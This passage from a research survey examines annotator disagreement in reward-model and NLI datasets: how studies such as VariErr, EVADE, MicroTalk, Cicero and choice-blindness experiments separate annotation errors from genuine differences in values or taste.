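RM-Bench does hint at whose preferences a reward model might miss. It varies the length of the right and wrong answers separately. The Bradley-Terry model trained on the English part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The model trained on the other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Length is also the feature that Zhang and colleagues' coders found most often in diverging pairs. Where no answer is correct, a reward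 model that strongly favors length will tend to match the preferences of people who like long answers, and a benchmark of this kind can't be used to count the people who don't.

Zhang and colleagues tested one of NVIDIA's reward models on pairs that divide people. The model had scored 94.1 on RewardBench, then the highest score of more than 140 models. On MultiPref, it matched 63.8% of individual labels, slightly fewer than the much smaller Bradley-Terry models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on that dataset. Its AUROC for finding divisive pairs was 0.400, the lowest of any model they tested. The gap between the rewards it gave a pair's two responses tended to be larger when annotators were sharply split than when they were not.

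## VariErr: using reasons to tell errors from valid differences

NVIDIA dropped the preferences furthest from the rest without asking whether the annotators had made a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues asked their own annotators that question. They worked on natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a reader assumes that one sentence, the premise, is true and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

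Although these labels have definitions, people often disagree about which one applies. The researchers randomly sampled 500 items from part of ChaosNLI, an earlier dataset in which 100 crowdworkers labelled each item. The original annotators had disagreed on all 500, so error rates on ordinary NLI data may differ.

### Two rounds of annotation

The four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, they gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. After the researchers set aside 331 "I don't know" answers, 1,933 label-explanation pairs remained.

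The second round began at least a month later. Each annotator read all the pairs for an item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The four annotators each judged 1,933 pairs, for a total of 7,732 judgments.

A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. If at least one of them does, the label is valid, and an item with two or more valid labels shows human label variation. Other annotators' judgments don't count under this rule. The researchers also report results under a peer rule, which upholds an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

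In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints (advertising inserts) might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they "can cost as much as $5".

| Label | Annotator | Explanation | Author's verdict | Peers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | Rejects | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | 1 | The premise says how low the price may be, not how high | Accepts | 3 of 3 |
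| Neutral | 3 | The premise gives no maximum price | Accepts | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | Rejects | 2 of 3 |

Entailment and contradiction are both errors here, and neutral is the only valid label. Annotator 2 probably mistook the lowest price for the usual price and noticed the mistake on rereading. Two of the other annotators still found the explanation convincing, so the peer rule would have kept the contradiction label.

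The two rules can also give opposite results the other way round. In another example, the premise is that students of human misery "can savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted. One annotator chose entailment because savouring something implies delight, and stood by this in the second round. Two of the other three rejected the explanation, so the label would count as an error under the peer rule. But the annotator's explanation was reasonable, since "savor" normally means "enjoy".

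### How many labels were errors

The annotators gave 878 labels across the 500 items, counting each label once per item however many people chose it. By the annotators' own verdicts, 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. The peer rule would nearly double the number of errors.

| Label | Labels given | Errors by authors' verdicts | Errors by peer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 (20%) | 86 (33%) |
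| Neutral | 403 | 23 (6%) | 68 (17%) |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 (25%) | 82 (39%) |
| All | 878 | 129 (15%) | 236 (27%) |

Some errors were plain slips. For an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator wrote that "the speaker does not understand", which seems to be an explanation for a different item. After the researchers removed the errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so mistakes accounted for only part of the disagreement.

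Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. This can't be a count of items with label errors, because the paper's own rule produces only 129 such errors. It may count items with at least one rejected explanation, since annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations.

Some of the 129 labels may not have been mistakes. Each annotator could see how many explanations supported each label, and some may have given up a defensible reading because nobody else shared it. Leaving out the annotators' names reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it.

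The rule also misses mistakes that annotators don't notice in their own explanations. In one premise, Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". Three annotators took this to mean that Tommy had hurt himself, and all three still judged their explanations valid on rereading. The sentence more likely describes Tommy hitting somebody else, a possibility that one of the three mentioned when adding a neutral label.

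### Finding the errors without a second round

The two rounds took each of the four annotators about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of paid work per item in total. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether cheaper methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

Two of the methods train a small language model on the labels and track its predictions during training. Datamaps flags labels to which the model keeps giving a low probability. Metadata Archaeology flags labels whose probabilities change in the same way as those of known errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead read the annotators' explanations and estimate how likely each is to make sense. The remaining methods rank labels by how few people chose them or how few peers accepted their explanations.

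| Method | Uses explanations | Errors in top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 14.7 | 14.7% |
| Metadata Archaeology | No | 18.3 | 17.7% |
| Datamaps | No | 23.7 | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 21 | 17.6% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 46 | 31.3% |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | No | 35 | 32.5% |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | No | 42 | 40.8% |
| Fewest acceptances from peers | Yes | 47 | 46.5% |

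Average precision is high when a method ranks most of the errors near the top of its list. GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the peers did. Access to the explanations can't fully explain GPT-4's result, because GPT-3.5 had the same access and did slightly worse than Datamaps. The highest average precision, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and using Datamaps to break ties.

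VariErr concludes that a few trained annotators can find errors better than 100 crowdworkers. But the comparison favours the four annotators, because their own second-round verdicts determined what counted as an error.

Deleting the top 100 labels on any of these lists would remove more valid labels than errors. On the peers' list, 53 of the 100 are valid. Nearly all the false alarms from the GPT models and the human methods were on items with more than one valid label, where a minority reading is most at risk of being deleted. A label's unpopularity is a useful clue that it may be wrong, but most of the labels that looked most suspicious by vote count were still defended by someone who had read the objections.

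### EVADE: language models in both rounds

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the annotators with language models. They used four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same 500 items. For each possible label, a model wrote as many distinct explanations as it could, with the option of writing none. It then scored each explanation from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a cut-off, which the researchers chose by comparing the results with human labels.

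The models seldom declined to defend a label, justifying on average nearly all of the three labels for each item, while the annotators averaged 1.76. Each model wrote between 3,920 and 8,845 explanations, compared with the annotators' 1,933. Because these models can argue for almost any label, a plausible explanation from one is weak evidence that a person would choose that label.

The models also scored explanations leniently when given them one at a time, with average scores of 0.71 to 0.85. When they were given competing explanations alongside, the averages fell to between 0.38 and 0.73. The best result came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model when it was given all four models' explanations. Its top 100 contained 31 of the errors annotators had found, and its average precision was 26.8%. GPT-4 had done better with the annotators' own explanations. The two small models did about as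 well as random ordering.

Zuo and colleagues then tested whether removing errors produces better training data. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict how 100 crowdworkers had split on 550 other items. A higher F1 score means a model is better at picking the right label. A lower Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence means the predicted split is closer to the actual one.

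| Training labels | BERT F1 | BERT KL | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Without the errors annotators found | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Without the errors the 70B Llama found | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| All three labels, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Zuo and colleagues emphasise that removing the errors found by language models worked better than removing the errors found by people. Compared with removing nothing, removing the errors found by language models improved F1 in all 24 combinations of language model, prompt and trained model they tried, but made the predicted split less accurate in 23. This could happen if the language models were deleting minority readings along with mistakes, which would make the most popular label easier to learn and the split harder.

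The last row of the table suggests that the KL score favors hedged predictions on these items. A BERT model trained to give every label a one-third chance scored better than one trained on the annotators' labels. Removing labels for any reason makes the training data less hedged, so it can worsen the score. The crowdworkers' split also includes their own mistakes, so a model can match it better by learning to expect some errors. The poor result for the annotators' corrections is therefore not good evidence that the corrections were wrong.

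Zuo and colleagues warn that their method may pick up social biases from language models and marginalise minority perspectives. They suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for further review.

### Same label, different reason

An annotator's label and reason can also vary separately. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations into eight types, such as "absence of mention", where the explanation says the premise doesn't contain the information, and "inferential knowledge", where it draws on what usually happens in the world. One trained annotator sorted all of VariErr's explanations and another 1,404 from LiveNLI, the dataset introduced in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. A second annotator sorted 100 from each dataset, and agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 on VariErr and 0.83 on LiveNLI.

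The researchers then measured how much the types of reason overlapped among four annotators who labelled the same item. A score of 1 means they all gave the same type.

| How the four labels split | Overlap in reasons, VariErr | Overlap in reasons, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

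On LiveNLI, the explanations of four people who agreed on the label overlapped hardly more than those of four people who had split evenly. Sharing a label should by itself produce some overlap, because most "absence of mention" explanations come with a neutral label.

In one case, two annotators both explained that the premise didn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. They seem to have read the text the same way but disagreed about what a missing fact implies, which clearer instructions might settle. Two people comparing chatbot answers could also both write "B is longer" and choose different answers, but if one likes detail and the other doesn't, no instruction will show that either is mistaken.

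Annotators also differed in the types of reasons they gave. One LiveNLI annotator drew on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another did so in 16%. In VariErr, 44% of one annotator's explanations were about absence of mention. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) later used VariErr's explanations to model individual annotators.

### Filtering annotators without reading their reasons

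Developers can also reduce noise by removing annotators who contradict themselves, which requires no written reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing annotators 5% of their items twice adds about 5% to the cost. Details of their own filtering experiment cast doubt on the 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts.

The ratings come from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone rated all 150 prompts, but nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore had to estimate consistency indirectly. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

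$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same person's ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median, then repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using 50 as the threshold.

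Compared with draws from all the annotators, draws from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% probably combines the two groups, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent half changed about one verdict in nine, and filtering out the more consistent half changed about one in 14.

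A high score on this measure also doesn't mean that an annotator has contradicted themselves. Suppose an annotator gives 5 to a question about browser cookies and 95 to a request for help stalking an ex-partner. Both concern privacy, so their ratings vary a great deal within the theme, but the two judgments are consistent. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful reader's ratings should vary.

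The filter may therefore favour people who react to a prompt's topic over people who react to its details. The less consistent half gave lower harm ratings, so removing them also removes many of the lenient verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who scored as inconsistent. Checking whether the filter excluded too many women or conservatives could therefore reveal no problem, even though the range of opinion had narrowed.

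The same paper has better evidence from people who rated the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had made up a preference on the spot in 14, had been confused about the task in four, and had a real but unsettled opinion in one.

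One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what came to the annotator's mind. Their guess is reasonable, and they could have tested it by asking for a written reason with each rating.

Filtering out annotators is also an imprecise way to remove errors. In VariErr's published examples alone, at least three of the four annotators reject one of their own explanations. A developer who dropped everyone who made a mistake would lose most of the team and the valid minority readings they had contributed.

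### Applying the procedure to preferences

No study appears to have used VariErr's two rounds on preference pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried them only on NLI. So did Zuo and colleagues, who knew of no other work that explicitly separates errors from valid variation. The share of errors in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is unknown, and VariErr's 14.7% can't be used to estimate it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* already has written reasons from several annotators per pair, so a developer could begin with the second round.

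Peers could check some of those reasons more fully than others. If an annotator rejects response B because it "gives the wrong year", a peer can look up the year, but if the reason is "B is too long", a peer can count the words and still not be able to check whether the length is a fault.

Suppose 30% of people prefer short answers and 70% prefer long ones, and everyone accepts only reasons that match their own preference. Under the peer rule, a reason needs support from at least two of three peers. A reason for the short answer would pass 22% of the time, and one for the long answer 78% of the time. Most of the minority's labels would count as errors, although nobody had misread anything.

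In principle the second round avoids this, because it asks judges whether an explanation makes sense for the label, not whether they would choose that label themselves. Someone who enjoys long answers can still see why "B is too long" is a reason to choose A. The VariErr results suggest that people may find it hard to separate the two questions. Peers rejected 118 explanations for neutral labels, and the annotators who wrote them stood by 92. Some of those annotators may have been stubborn, but they were trained linguists working with defined labels, and disputes over taste or values would probably be harder to judge.

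Here is how the procedure would probably treat the four reasons for choosing B in the example about the neighbour and the cat:

| Reason | Author, on rereading | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't threaten a neighbour over a cat" | Keeps it | Divided by their own values |
| "A tells her to call the police" | Withdraws it | Reject it |
| "The neighbour is probably old and lonely" | Keeps it | Divided, since the prompt doesn't say |
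| "More detailed" | May keep it without looking | Reject it, since B is shorter |

Relying on annotators' verdicts on their own reasons keeps the objection to threats and catches the mistake about a nonexistent police call. It works less well with careless annotators, who may approve their own comments as carelessly as they wrote them. It also gives the same result for the objection to threats and the guess about the lonely neighbour. These need different remedies, so somebody still has to read the reasons.

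A developer could learn more from the peers by asking them separately whether the reason describes the prompt and responses correctly and whether someone could sensibly choose on that basis. If the peers clearly judged the description inaccurate, the developer would have grounds to send the label back to its author. For "B is too long", the peers could confirm that B is the longer response, and the author would decide whether that counts against it.

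## Deliberation experiments: what happens when annotators read each other's reasons

The VariErr annotators judged one another's reasons but could not argue back. Other researchers have shown crowdworkers a reason for the opposite answer and let them change their answers, or put people who disagreed into a chat together.

A developer could test why annotators disagree by having them read each other's reasons. In the example about the neighbour and the cat, the annotator who thought response A mentioned the police would probably switch after reading "A is only a letter". The annotator who wouldn't threaten a neighbour over a cat has made no mistake and should still choose B. The one who pictured a lonely old neighbour might drop that assumption after seeing that nobody else had made it.

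The test can go wrong in both directions. People give in because they are tired, outnumbered or facing a more confident writer, so a real difference in values can seem to disappear. They also defend misreadings out of stubbornness, which can look like a difference in values. Some people sincerely change their values when they read a good argument.

Suppose 60 of 100 disagreements come from misreadings and 40 from values, and exchanging reasons resolves 48 of the misreadings and 12 of the value disagreements. A developer who treated all 60 resolved disagreements as corrected mistakes would erase 12 real minority views. Of the 40 unresolved disagreements, 12 would still come from misreadings.

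### MicroTalk: one argument from the other side

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether a sentence implies that a person has lived in a place. Under the task's official rules, a national official counts as having lived in the country they serve, but working somewhere is not enough. One sentence mentioned the United States and "Bush and his secretary of state", so workers had to infer that Bush was the president and apply the rule about officials.

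In the full procedure, a worker answers the question, writes a reason, then reads a reason for the opposite answer and decides whether to switch. The 116 workers who did all this were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for 51 workers who only answered.

More than half of that gain appeared before anyone read an opposing argument. When workers had to write reasons, 66% of their initial answers were already right. Drapeau and colleagues caution that different kinds of people may have stayed in the two groups. If writing a reason does change how people answer, a preference dataset with written reasons will contain somewhat different labels from one without them.

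The researchers also tested how much the quality of the argument matters. Workers switched answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% after reading one the researchers wrote. But switches that followed the researchers' arguments were no more likely to end at the right answer. In an early prototype, almost as many people switched away from a correct answer after reading a bad argument as switched to a correct answer after reading a good one.

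This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the test on preferences. Researchers can check whether a persuasive writer misled people when a question has an official answer, but they have no such check when one annotator persuades another to stop preferring short answers.

Drapeau and colleagues dealt with bad arguments by keeping only workers whose reasons scored as complex on a readability formula based on word and sentence length. These workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering. When three of the four researchers later tried the filter for the Cicero experiments described below, it shrank the pool of workers without improving their quality. A developer collecting preferences has another reason to avoid the filter, because people who write simply may also want different things from a chatbot.

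With the filter, the whole procedure reached 84% accuracy. For the same money, a majority vote reached 58%, and a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers reached 64%. Buying more votes barely helped, because most workers were making the same mistakes. A well-informed minority could correct them only by explaining why they were wrong. However, the researchers chose 20 sentences for which the correct answer was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would also have raised accuracy.

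### Cicero: arguing in real time

Someone who reads a stored argument can't raise an objection and get a reply, so *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) had workers who disagreed talk in pairs over live text chat. The experiment used the 20 sentences from MicroTalk and three similar ones. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who chatted, and by 6.8 points among 12 workers who each read a stored argument. A chat took nearly four minutes on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering.

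Another 12 workers solved word puzzles. In a practice puzzle, they had to choose "business", "card" or "knot" to match the clues "suit" or "tie" while avoiding any link to "corporation" or "speed". The best answer is "card", because businesses are corporations and a knot is a unit of speed. Chatting raised accuracy on the real puzzles from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers had checked in advance that each puzzle had a single best answer.

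Chen and colleagues also read the chats to see why people changed their answers.

| Why workers changed their answers | Sentences | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| They learned something about the task | 18% | 17% |
| They agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |
| An argument convinced them | 79% | 55% |

Annotators who change their answers because they learned a rule or agreed on a meaning have cleared up a misunderstanding. When annotators say an argument convinced them, the change is harder to interpret, because they may have noticed a mistake or may have given in. A written reason for the final answer would help to separate these cases.

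After each chat, Cicero can pair the same worker with someone else who disagrees. This lets a minority view spread, because a worker who adopts it may next be paired with someone who still holds their old opinion. One worker told a partner that they had also picked "window" at first, until somebody pointed out that bridge is a card game.

The same design could pressure a minority into giving in when the dispute is about values. If seven annotators prefer A and three prefer B, each of the three could face seven opponents, while each of the seven would face at most three. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of giving in during any chat simply to end it. Ignoring how each switch would alter later pairings, each minority annotator would have a 52% chance of giving in at some point, compared with 27% for each majority annotator. Cicero lets either person end a chat when agreement seems impossible,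 which should ease the pressure.

### Disputes that workers could call irresolvable

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) allowed that some disputes might have no correct answer. They recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, with the official definitions on screen. In the other, they decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, with no definition provided.

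Workers labelled the texts alone, then discussed their disagreements in writing in groups of three, each with one dissenter. After two rounds of discussion, everyone privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The researchers counted a dispute as resolved only if the whole group chose the same label.

The paper does not report the overall share of disputes resolved, but it can be partly worked out from one of the statistical tests. The researchers took the 136 groups that began split two against one and tested whether half of them ended with everyone choosing the majority's answer. Assuming they used the standard continuity correction, the published result implies that either 63 or 73 groups (46% or 54%) ended that way. In the rest, either the dissenter persuaded the other two or the group never agreed.

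Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink. The result is weak evidence for this, because there is no reason to think that half is the share a group free of social pressure would produce. Perhaps half the dissenters had misread the text and rightly changed their minds, or perhaps many of them gave up. Knowing how often the dissenter won would help, but the paper combines those cases with the disputes that nobody settled.

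The payment scheme also encouraged agreement. The researchers offered each worker an extra 50 cents whenever the whole group chose the expert answer. Few texts had an expert answer, so they ended up paying every group that agreed on a label. Someone who stood by an unpopular reading therefore risked their own bonus and everyone else's. Hiding the final answers until everyone had chosen made it harder to coordinate, but the dissenter had already seen what the others thought during two rounds of chat.

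### Which disagreements lasted

After the discussion, each worker chose possible causes of the disagreement from a list of six. Three of these causes made agreement significantly less likely. For each of the three, the table shows the estimated effect if every member chose it, in a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of agreeing.

| Cause named by the whole group | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|
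| The answer depends on personal taste | 10% |
| The text contains evidence for both answers | 19% |
| People define the category differently | 19% |

The result for taste matches the test's prediction. But the analysis used the causes that workers named after arguing, and those who had failed to persuade anyone may have decided that the disagreement was a matter of taste. The workers had also guessed at causes before the discussion, and using those guesses instead would have avoided this problem.

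The result for definitions suggests that some lasting disputes are not clashes of values. Two people who define sarcasm differently can understand each other perfectly and still disagree, and a clearer definition might settle the dispute.

Missing context did not significantly affect whether a group agreed. But among the groups that agreed, those that blamed missing context were more likely to reach the correct answer. Those that thought the text required expertise were less likely to, which suggests that some of them agreed on a guess.

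Sarcasm disputes were no harder to resolve than disputes over the sentences, once the analysis accounted for the causes workers named. Some workers changed their minds about a review simply because they reread it and saw it was a joke. A developer therefore can't safely label a whole task "subjective" and assume discussion will be useless.

Groups also agreed less often when their members wrote similar amounts. People with a real difference of opinion may keep answering each other, while someone who has spotted their own mistake has little more to say. But someone who has lost patience also stops typing, and word counts can't distinguish the two cases.

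There is some evidence that the arguments themselves made workers more accurate. On 25 sentences with official answers, workers improved after discussion. Those who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw how others had voted but could not discuss it, did not detectably improve. These comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed small effects.

The results also leave out some dissenters. The researchers excluded 110 of their 418 groups because too many members, or the dissenter, had dropped out. The analysis would therefore miss any dissenter who left rather than defend an unpopular answer.

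### Revolt: making new categories from the reasons

When annotators disagree over a definition, a developer does not have to make them settle on one label. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses vague or incomplete guidelines, which lead workers to interpret the same concept differently. Screening workers does not solve this problem and can lead a developer to reject honest work.

In Revolt, workers label items independently and explain their labels where they disagree. They then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into new categories. The developer decides afterwards how to label each category, so nobody has to anticipate every borderline case in the guidelines.

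The same approach could work for preference labels. Suppose a user writes that she has failed an exam. One annotator prefers the response with a revision plan because it is more informative, and another prefers the sympathetic response because it is more supportive. The developer could record the revision plan as more informative and the sympathetic response as more supportive, instead of asking the annotators to agree on which is more "helpful".

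This preserves both judgments, but the developer still has to decide which response the chatbot should give. New categories also help less when two people describe the responses the same way but want different things. If both say A is blunter and B is kinder, splitting "helpful" into bluntness and kindness will not settle which is better.

### What to record before and after the exchange

To use the test on preference data, a dataset builder would record each annotator's label and reason before the exchange, and both again afterwards. The final reason matters because the same change of label can come from a corrected mistake or from surrender. Here is how a developer might read the results for annotators who first chose B in the example about the neighbour and the cat:

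| Final label and reason | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A: "I missed that it's only a letter" | Misreading | Use the new label |
| A: "Fine, A then" | Possibly gave in | Keep the first label and ask again privately |
| B: "I know it's only a letter, but it's still a threat" | Values | Keep the label as a minority view |
| B: "It would upset an old man living alone" | Hidden context | Add the neighbour's age to the prompt and ask again |
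| B: "More detailed" | Possible carelessness | Check the annotator's other work |

The builder should also save the reason each annotator read, since a well-written reason may change more minds regardless of its merits. The builder can reduce the pressure on people in the minority by hiding the vote count, paying annotators the same whether or not they agree, and letting them say that both choices are reasonable.

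An annotator's first label should stay in the dataset even if they later change their mind. If the developer overwrites it, a minority that gave in will look like part of a unanimous vote, and nobody will be able to check.

As a control, some annotators should judge the pair again without reading anyone's reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed 32% of their choices after three days without seeing any counterarguments. If 32% of annotators switched without reading reasons and 40% switched after reading opposing reasons, the reasons would account for only about eight percentage points of the switching.

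## Swapped-choice experiments: whether stated reasons explain the choice

An annotator who rejects a response and writes "too long" may have rejected it for another reason and thought of its length only when asked. If this happens often, a developer who sorts disagreements by annotators' written reasons may misjudge what caused them. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In one method, an experimenter hands people the option they just turned down and asks why they chose it.

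### Four identical pairs of stockings

In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

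Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause and reporting it, rather than by remembering what actually caused it. The report will be correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The length of a chatbot's answer often meets both conditions, but most people would consider the answer's position on the screen an absurd reason to prefer it.

In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. But he had the same accent in both versions, so their dislike of him had probably made the accent irritating. An annotator who dislikes a response's politics might likewise complain about its format, and a developer would then mistake a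 difference in values for a difference in taste.

These experiments can't show how often everyday reasons are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also argues that their results don't hold up once demand characteristics (cues about what the experimenter expects) are considered. An interviewer who asks which stockings are best implies that they differ, and someone who has just chosen a pair may not want to admit choosing it because it was last in the row.

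The stockings experiment also shows only that position influenced the group. It can't identify which shoppers it influenced.

### Handed the wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

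Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when suspicions they reported afterwards are included. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". When asked, 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing said they would spot such a swap.

Some of the reasons mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so they could not have explained the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Raters who did not know which choices were real found the reasons for swapped and real choices equally emotional, specific and confident.

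Most of these reasons were only a few words long, which may have hidden any difference. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) therefore encouraged some of their 80 new participants to talk for up to a minute. They compared 228 reasons for real choices with 163 for swapped ones, counting hedges, pauses, laughter and types of word. Two of the 47 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. In the longer answers, people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives when explaining real choices, but neither difference appeared in the 2005 data. A developer therefore probably can't pick out made-up reasons by their style.

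In both studies, the experimenter misled people about what they had chosen. Annotators normally explain choices they actually made, and may remember what they noticed while deciding. The experiments show that people can give a convincing reason without such a memory, but not how often they do so when they haven't been misled. Johansson and colleagues call the idea that most reasons are made up a "radical reading" of their results.

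### Reversed moral opinions

People might defend their values more firmly than their taste in faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general moral principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. They then asked everyone to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

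By then, a hidden paper slip had come away from the page, reversing two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to do so.

Participants corrected about half of the reversals, but 69% missed at least one. At least once, 53% of participants then argued for the view they had just rejected, clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking.

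The raters also used the transcripts to estimate where each argument belonged on the 9-point scale. For reversed statements, their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the rating the participant now appeared to have given, compared with 0.59 for unaltered statements. Participants who appeared to have given an extreme rating argued for an extreme position, even though it was the opposite of their own.

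Swapped-choice results weaken the case for treating a moral reason as proof of a lasting value. The annotator who wrote "I wouldn't threaten a neighbour over a cat" might have defended the stern letter just as sincerely if the page had shown it as their choice. A developer could check whether the value lasts by giving the same person other prompts that involve threats.

However, someone who argues for the other side may still have had an opinion. A person can see good arguments both for and against email surveillance and recall whichever ones fit the rating in front of them. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no real views on the main current moral debates, and suggest that people may instead be flexible.

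### The same trick with chatbot responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference data. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from the Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. After 10 of the choices, workers saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. In four of those 10 cases, the page showed the response they had rejected. Workers objected to only 9% of the swaps.

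| Swapped item | People | Noticed at the time | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 120 | 13% | At most 26% |
| Moral principles | 81 | 34% | 44% |
| Current issues | 79 | 49% | 50% |
| Chatbot responses | 50 | 9% | Not given per swap |

The figure for chatbot responses probably understates how many swaps workers noticed, because it counts only written objections. In all, 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website was faulty, or decided that complaining wasn't worth the trouble.

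Many workers may also have had little preference to begin with. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. And they couldn't compare the two responses while writing their reasons, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both on screen.

Wu used language models to sort the 200 reasons by content, then checked the results.

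| What the worker wrote about the swapped response | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that it was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Something that fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Something that fits the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu emphasises that workers did not object to 91% of swaps. For anyone who wants to use written reasons, it matters more that workers described their original choice more often than the swapped-in response. Many of them seem to have remembered something about their real preference even when the page showed the other response as their choice.

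The same figures give a rough estimate of how often written reasons would expose misclicks. Suppose annotators misclick 200 times, and each time the next page displays the clicked response and asks for a reason. At Wu's rates, they would report 18 of the misclicks. Another 69 reasons would describe the response they had meant to choose, so a developer could find those misclicks by comparing the reason with both responses. In 42 cases, the annotator would defend the misclick with details that fit the clicked response, and the error would look like a considered minority view. The other 71 reasons would be too vague to help.

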